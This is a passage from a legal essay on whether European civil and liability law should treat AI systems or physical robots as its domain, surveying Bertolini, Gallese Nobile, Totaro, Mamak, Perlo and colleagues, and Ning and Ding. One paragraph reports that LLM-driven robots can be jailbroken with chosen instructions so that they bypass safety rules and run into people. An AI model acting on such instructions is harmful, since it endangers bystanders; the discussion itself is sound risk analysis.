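Her claim against the maker of the phone app would still be harder to win. Under the new directive's recitals, mere information is not a product, so the company could argue that it gave her bad information, not defective software. A flaw that a model has learned looks more like a software defect than a misprint in a guidebook, but a court would have to decide. Her own carelessness could also reduce her compensation.

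If a separate delivery firm runs the robot, the cyclist might want to sue that firm too. Parliament's 2020 draft would have covered the firm as an operator, but it never became law. Unless the firm counts as the manufacturer or has another role in the supply chain, she has to rely on national liability rules, which may well treat a moving machine differently from advice on a screen.

### The question of influence

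Księżak and Wojtczak describe an EU debate that began with robots and "was then redirected to AI and AI systems". They do not claim that "AI versus Robot" influenced the legislation, and none of this shows that it did.

The change had begun well before their article appeared. The European Parliament lists several earlier documents in the opening of its liability resolution: Commission papers on artificial intelligence from April and December 2018, an expert group's definition of AI from April 2019, and another group's report on liability for AI from November 2019. The Commission's April 2018 paper, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, already described AI systems as either purely software-based or embedded in hardware, and Parliament's 2020 wording closely follows that description.

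Work on the ethics resolution was also well under way by the spring of 2020. Parltrack's *Activities of Stéphane SÉJOURNÉ related to 2020/2012(INL)* includes amendments from 29 May to a draft that already referred to "artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies". International organisations are another likely source for the AI Act's final definition, since the European Commission page lists close alignment with them as one of the definition's aims.

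The article might still have persuaded an official or a member of Parliament, but similar wording is not evidence of that, especially since the Commission was using those words in 2018. A citation in the preparatory documents, or an account from someone who took part in the drafting, would be evidence.

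## How other scholars have answered the question

Other scholars seem to have taken little notice of "AI versus Robot". Web searches turn up only one citation by anyone except its authors, though a full citation index might list more. In a 2022 footnote, Pfeifer-Chomiczewska called the idea of basing European civil law on AI instead of robots "noteworthy", without discussing it further. She is a colleague of Księżak's at Łódź, where she teaches in the civil law department. The grant number on her article differs from theirs only in the year, so the same grant may have paid for both.

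Her article offers a small test of their view because it applies Polish contract law to AI with and without a body. Her example of an AI system that works badly is a recruitment program that Amazon trained on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and abandoned when it turned out to discriminate against women. Under the Polish Civil Code, a contractor is not responsible for a defect that comes from material the customer supplied, so a business that ordered such a system and chose the training data might have no warranty claim. The rule is the same whether the contractor delivers a program or a robot. But Pfeifer-Chomiczewska thinks that existing law can deal with such contracts to a considerable extent, and she expects much more trouble when a machine becomes a party to one. Her analysis supports Księżak and Wojtczak's view about bodies more than their view that new law is needed.

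Most of the wider debate addresses the same question without addressing their article.

### A toy duck and a loophole

In *Regulating Smart Robots and Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, Gallese Nobile (2023) reached much the same conclusion as Księżak and Wojtczak, without citing them. She wanted lawmakers to base the distinction on a system's effects on people and society, "not on the presence of a physical body". The same rules would cover AI software in any device. Machines that are not smart, such as simple assembly-line robots, would stay under ordinary product and machinery law.

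Her main reason is that if only smart robots came under special rules, a company could avoid those rules by selling the machine and the software separately. Neither would be a smart robot on its own, and the buyer could put them together at home.

Parliament's 2017 criteria left out AI without a body, and Gallese Nobile argued that they might also cover machines with no AI. She imagined a toy duck on wheels that turns when it meets an obstacle, wakes itself with a timer and changes its song when the light changes. It has a body and a sensor, adapts to its surroundings and is not alive, so in her view it counts as a smart robot, even if it contains only circuits and no software. This is a little unfair to Parliament, which also required a smart robot to analyse its data, and a circuit that changes a song barely analyses anything. The loophole argument doesn't depend on this example, however,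 and it is a good reason not to build a law around the finished robot.

### Bertolini's case against one law for AI

Gallese Nobile wanted separate rules for each sector alongside a general AI law. Bertolini (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, opposed any general law on AI. He wrote the study to advise the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, not to reply to Księżak and Wojtczak.

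Part of his objection is that nobody can say what AI is. Dictionaries define it as machines with human-like abilities, which doesn't fit the systems people build. Researchers come closer to agreeing on a definition, something like the ability to achieve goals in an environment, but it covers far too much. AI is also "a moving target", because people stop calling an application AI once technology advances. A law on something so poorly defined would include too much or too little, and the resulting lawsuits might discourage useful products.

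A better definition would not satisfy Bertolini, because he thinks AI systems have too little in common. Face recognition that unlocks a phone raises far fewer worries than face recognition used for mass surveillance. European countries already have separate liability rules for medical malpractice, road traffic, nuclear energy and the acts of children. Bertolini sees no reason why a misdiagnosis and a collision should fall under one rule just because hospitals and car makers both start using AI.

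He also distrusted sorting AI into high and low risk, the method Parliament adopted three months later. He argued that nobody had the data to calculate the risks, and that a diagnostic program is not necessarily safer than a driverless car. He did not trust rules that apply equally to every product either. The 1985 directive on defective products covered them all equally on paper, but the cases that reached court mostly involved simple products and those that caused serious harm, such as medicines, because few victims will pay for complex litigation over a small loss. The same could happen with software, which the EU later brought under product liability, even with easier rules of proof.

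Bertolini wants lawmakers to look at one class of applications at a time and ask whether existing law already works. If it doesn't, they should make the party best able to control the risk strictly liable to the victim. That party can then spread the cost through prices, insurance, contracts or later lawsuits against others.

*AI & Civil Liability*, a later policy paper that takes the same position, uses a car accident to explain why the victim needs a single defendant. When two ordinary cars collide, one of the drivers is usually responsible. If one car partly drives itself, its driver may be responsible for switching on the system at the wrong moment or failing to take back control, but the manufacturer, the owner, the road operator or the company providing the data connection might be responsible instead. A victim who has to work out which of them caused the crash may give up the claim.

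Bertolini applied his method to four classes. He found industrial robots well regulated and drones nearly so. He concluded that automated cars needed EU legislation, and that AI in medical diagnosis needed rules to protect doctors from excessive lawsuits while still compensating patients. Most of these classes consist of physical machines, but he separated them by function and setting, and the medical class includes software without a body.

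Bertolini was also willing to consider legal personality for some AI, as a way to pool money and responsibility like a company. He thought it might suit services to which many parties contribute, such as AI that operates on capital markets, better than products such as driverless cars. This was nearly the opposite of what the European Parliament had suggested in 2017, which was personality for sophisticated robots.

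### How far the authors answer him

Księżak and Wojtczak cite this study in their 2023 book, where they call the "moving target" remark "very pertinent" and refer readers to Bertolini's survey of definitions. They still keep AI as their field.

Their advice to define AI ad hoc reasonably answers the problem of definition. Lawmakers can define AI differently for copyright and for accidents, and revise each definition as technology changes. But this does not answer Bertolini's other objection. A misdiagnosis and a collision may still need different liability rules, however well a statute defines AI. And if every regulation defines AI to suit its own subject, lawmakers are already well on their way to regulating by subject, as he recommended.

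Księżak and Wojtczak have a better answer available, although they do not present it as a reply to him. Their book is about the general concepts of private law, such as consent, fault and legal capacity, and they set aside detailed EU legislation as a changeable "overlay" on those concepts. If a machine chooses the terms of a contract and gets them badly wrong, the question of whether the contract binds the person who used the machine is much the same for a cargo of wheat as for a hotel room. A legal system could answer it with one rule for all AI and still keep separate accident rules for cars and hospitals. AI is therefore a plausible domain for rules about consent and contracts, but a less plausible one for rules about liability, which was Parliament's main worry.

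Part of Bertolini's case is also out of date. In 2020 he wrote that the vast majority of AI research aimed at specific tools with well-defined functions. Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, describe AI agents that companies now deploy as software engineers, customer service representatives and personal assistants. One general-purpose model may do all three jobs, so its developer no longer clearly belongs to one class. Bertolini could fairly reply that he classifies applications, not models, and that a court need only ask what the system was doing when it caused the harm.

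### Autonomy as a narrower test

If "AI" covers too much, lawmakers might use autonomy as the test instead. Totaro (2023), in *Machine or Robot?*, tried to define autonomy precisely enough for legal use, mainly with self-driving cars in mind. He found the engineers' notion too broad because it covers any system that can sense its surroundings, decide what to do and act, including driver-assistance systems and some production-line machines.

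Totaro added two conditions. The system must be free of direct human control, and it must be able to plan and revise its own steps towards a goal that a human has set, so that its operator cannot fully predict those steps. He divided control over a car into handling it, watching over it and planning the journey. Someone who does all three has direct control, but someone who only watches and plans does not, nor does a passenger who only chooses the destination.

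Totaro compared such a machine to a clerk. Under article 2049 of the Italian Civil Code, a principal must pay for harm that a clerk causes while carrying out an assigned task, even though the clerk decided on the individual steps. Totaro used this rule to explain what kind of autonomy matters in law, and left open who should pay for accidents with self-driving cars.

Although he wrote about physical machines, the comparison gives no reason to require a body. A clerk can do damage by driving a van or by placing a bad order over the telephone, and a trading program can do damage in the second way. His test would also exclude simple photo-editing software. Its weakness is that the result depends on what the human is doing at the time. The same car could pass the test on the motorway and fail it when the driver takes the wheel. That may be tolerable in a rule about who pays for an accident, but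 it would be awkward in a rule about which cars need registration.

### The case for keeping robots separate

In *Robotics, AI and Criminal Law*, Mamak (2023) treats robots with bodies as a separate legal problem. He is a philosopher and criminal lawyer at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków and the University of Helsinki who writes about crimes against robots. The law already protects a robot as its owner's property. Mamak gives a different reason to protect it, drawn from phenomenology, the study of how people experience things. On this approach, the law should consider both what the machine is and how people respond to it as it moves among them.

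A body might matter here because people can see what is done to it. Suppose a man beats a humanoid robot in a playground. He damages someone's property, but he may also distress the children watching. They would not notice if he deleted a program from a server.

Mamak's approach is compatible with Księżak and Wojtczak's view that only the robot's owner has a civil claim. The state can punish conduct for its effect on the public, but a civil claim needs a claimant with an interest of their own. Mamak's approach is a serious reason to treat robots separately in criminal law. It is a weaker reason to do so in civil law, because the attachments that might deserve protection there are not limited to robots.

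Anyone who chooses robots as the domain of regulation also has to define them. Mamak, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) devote an article, *Robot kingdom*, to "the difficulty of finding the definition of robots". Gallese Nobile asks whether a smart dishwasher or a phone that controls a house's doors and lights is a robot, and what legal difference the answer would make. Bertolini's complaint that AI has no clear boundary is therefore a poor argument for going back to robots.

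Gless and Whalen-Bridge, in their *Introduction* to a Cambridge University Press volume on human–robot interaction, also prefer "robot" to "AI system". They want to keep the common understanding of a robot as an automated machine that performs specific tasks quickly and precisely with little or no human intervention. The volume is largely about criminal law and evidence, including whether a robot that perceived part of a crime could be a sort of witness.

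The editors differ from Księżak and Wojtczak mostly in terminology. They use "robot" for something close to what Księżak and Wojtczak call AI. Their first examples of robots are chatbots and search systems, and one of the definitions they adopt covers any system, with or without a body, that senses information, processes it and decides for itself whether and how to respond. Readers of the book can follow this because the editors explain it. If a statute used the word this way without defining it, people would go to court over whether a chatbot was a robot.

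### What a body adds

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, give the most detailed account of why it matters whether an AI has a body. They point out that a robot can hit, cut or bump into someone, and that a household robot might put a full glass of milk on a tilted table. Systems trained in simulations may behave differently in the real world. Robots that run on language models are also vulnerable to "jailbreaking", as the models themselves are. An attacker could use carefully chosen instructions to get round a robot's safety rules and make it run into people.

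Perlo and colleagues also expect robots to be worse for privacy, because robots can take cameras and microphones into new places. A phone can do this too, but only if a person carries it. They think people may grow more dependent on a machine with a physical presence and human-like features than on a chatbot.

They acknowledge that many of these risks extend those of virtual AI, and that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing term for newer kinds of robotics. On compensation, they say that virtual AI also raises liability problems, but that physical damage makes clear rules more important.

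The laws that Perlo and colleagues examine mostly deal with particular kinds of machine, as Bertolini would want. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes designated companies legally liable while a car drives itself. In Germany, the human still counts as the driver if the car can ask for help, but with more advanced automation the vehicle's "keeper" is strictly liable for injuries. The EU requires a remote pilot to take responsibility for every drone flight. Perlo and colleagues doubt that lawmakers could easily extend the rules for cars to home-care robots, which have no comparable body of law. They are especially concerned that nobody has a suitable way to certify robots that move freely between homes, shops and schools. That is a good argument for more safety law about robots, but it does not show that someone injured by a robot needs a different civil claim from someone harmed by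 software.

Ning and Ding, who do not cite "AI versus Robot", classify machines on four dimensions, one of which is embodiment. The other three are computing, social integration and "thinking", which includes setting goals and planning. Assessors would score a machine as minimal, moderate or deep on each dimension and place it in one of three tiers. Social integration counts most, because people who rely on a machine can suffer when it changes or disappears.

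| Tier | Examples with a body | Examples without a body | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confined actors | Industrial robot arms | Recommendation algorithms, diagnostic AI | Stricter product liability and safety certification |
| Socially-aware interactors | Companion and elder-care robots | AI tutors, customer service agents | Duties of care, transparency and some protection against arbitrary shutdown |
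| Fully integrated agents | Future robotic partners | None, on a strict reading | Limited legal personality |

In the lower two tiers, whether a system has a body makes little difference. A robot arm is treated like a recommendation algorithm, and a care robot like an AI tutor. A system can also change tiers while its hardware stays the same, as when a cleaning robot becomes an old person's main companion. The protection against shutdown is for the human's sake, much as in Księżak and Wojtczak's discussion of care robots.

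Unlike the lower tiers, the top tier requires deep integration in all four dimensions, including the physical one. Read strictly, this rules out legal personality for any AI without a body, however capable or socially important. Ning and Ding do not defend this result, and it fits badly with their view that social integration matters most. Księżak and Wojtczak also base legal status on social role, but they are more consistent because they do not require a body.

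Ning and Ding admit that nobody has validated their combined scores, and that companies might design products to stay in a lower tier. They also concede that algorithmic trading systems may need different measures, since these systems do not deal with people in recognisable social ways. This is a serious gap in a general scheme, because trading systems can cause large losses.
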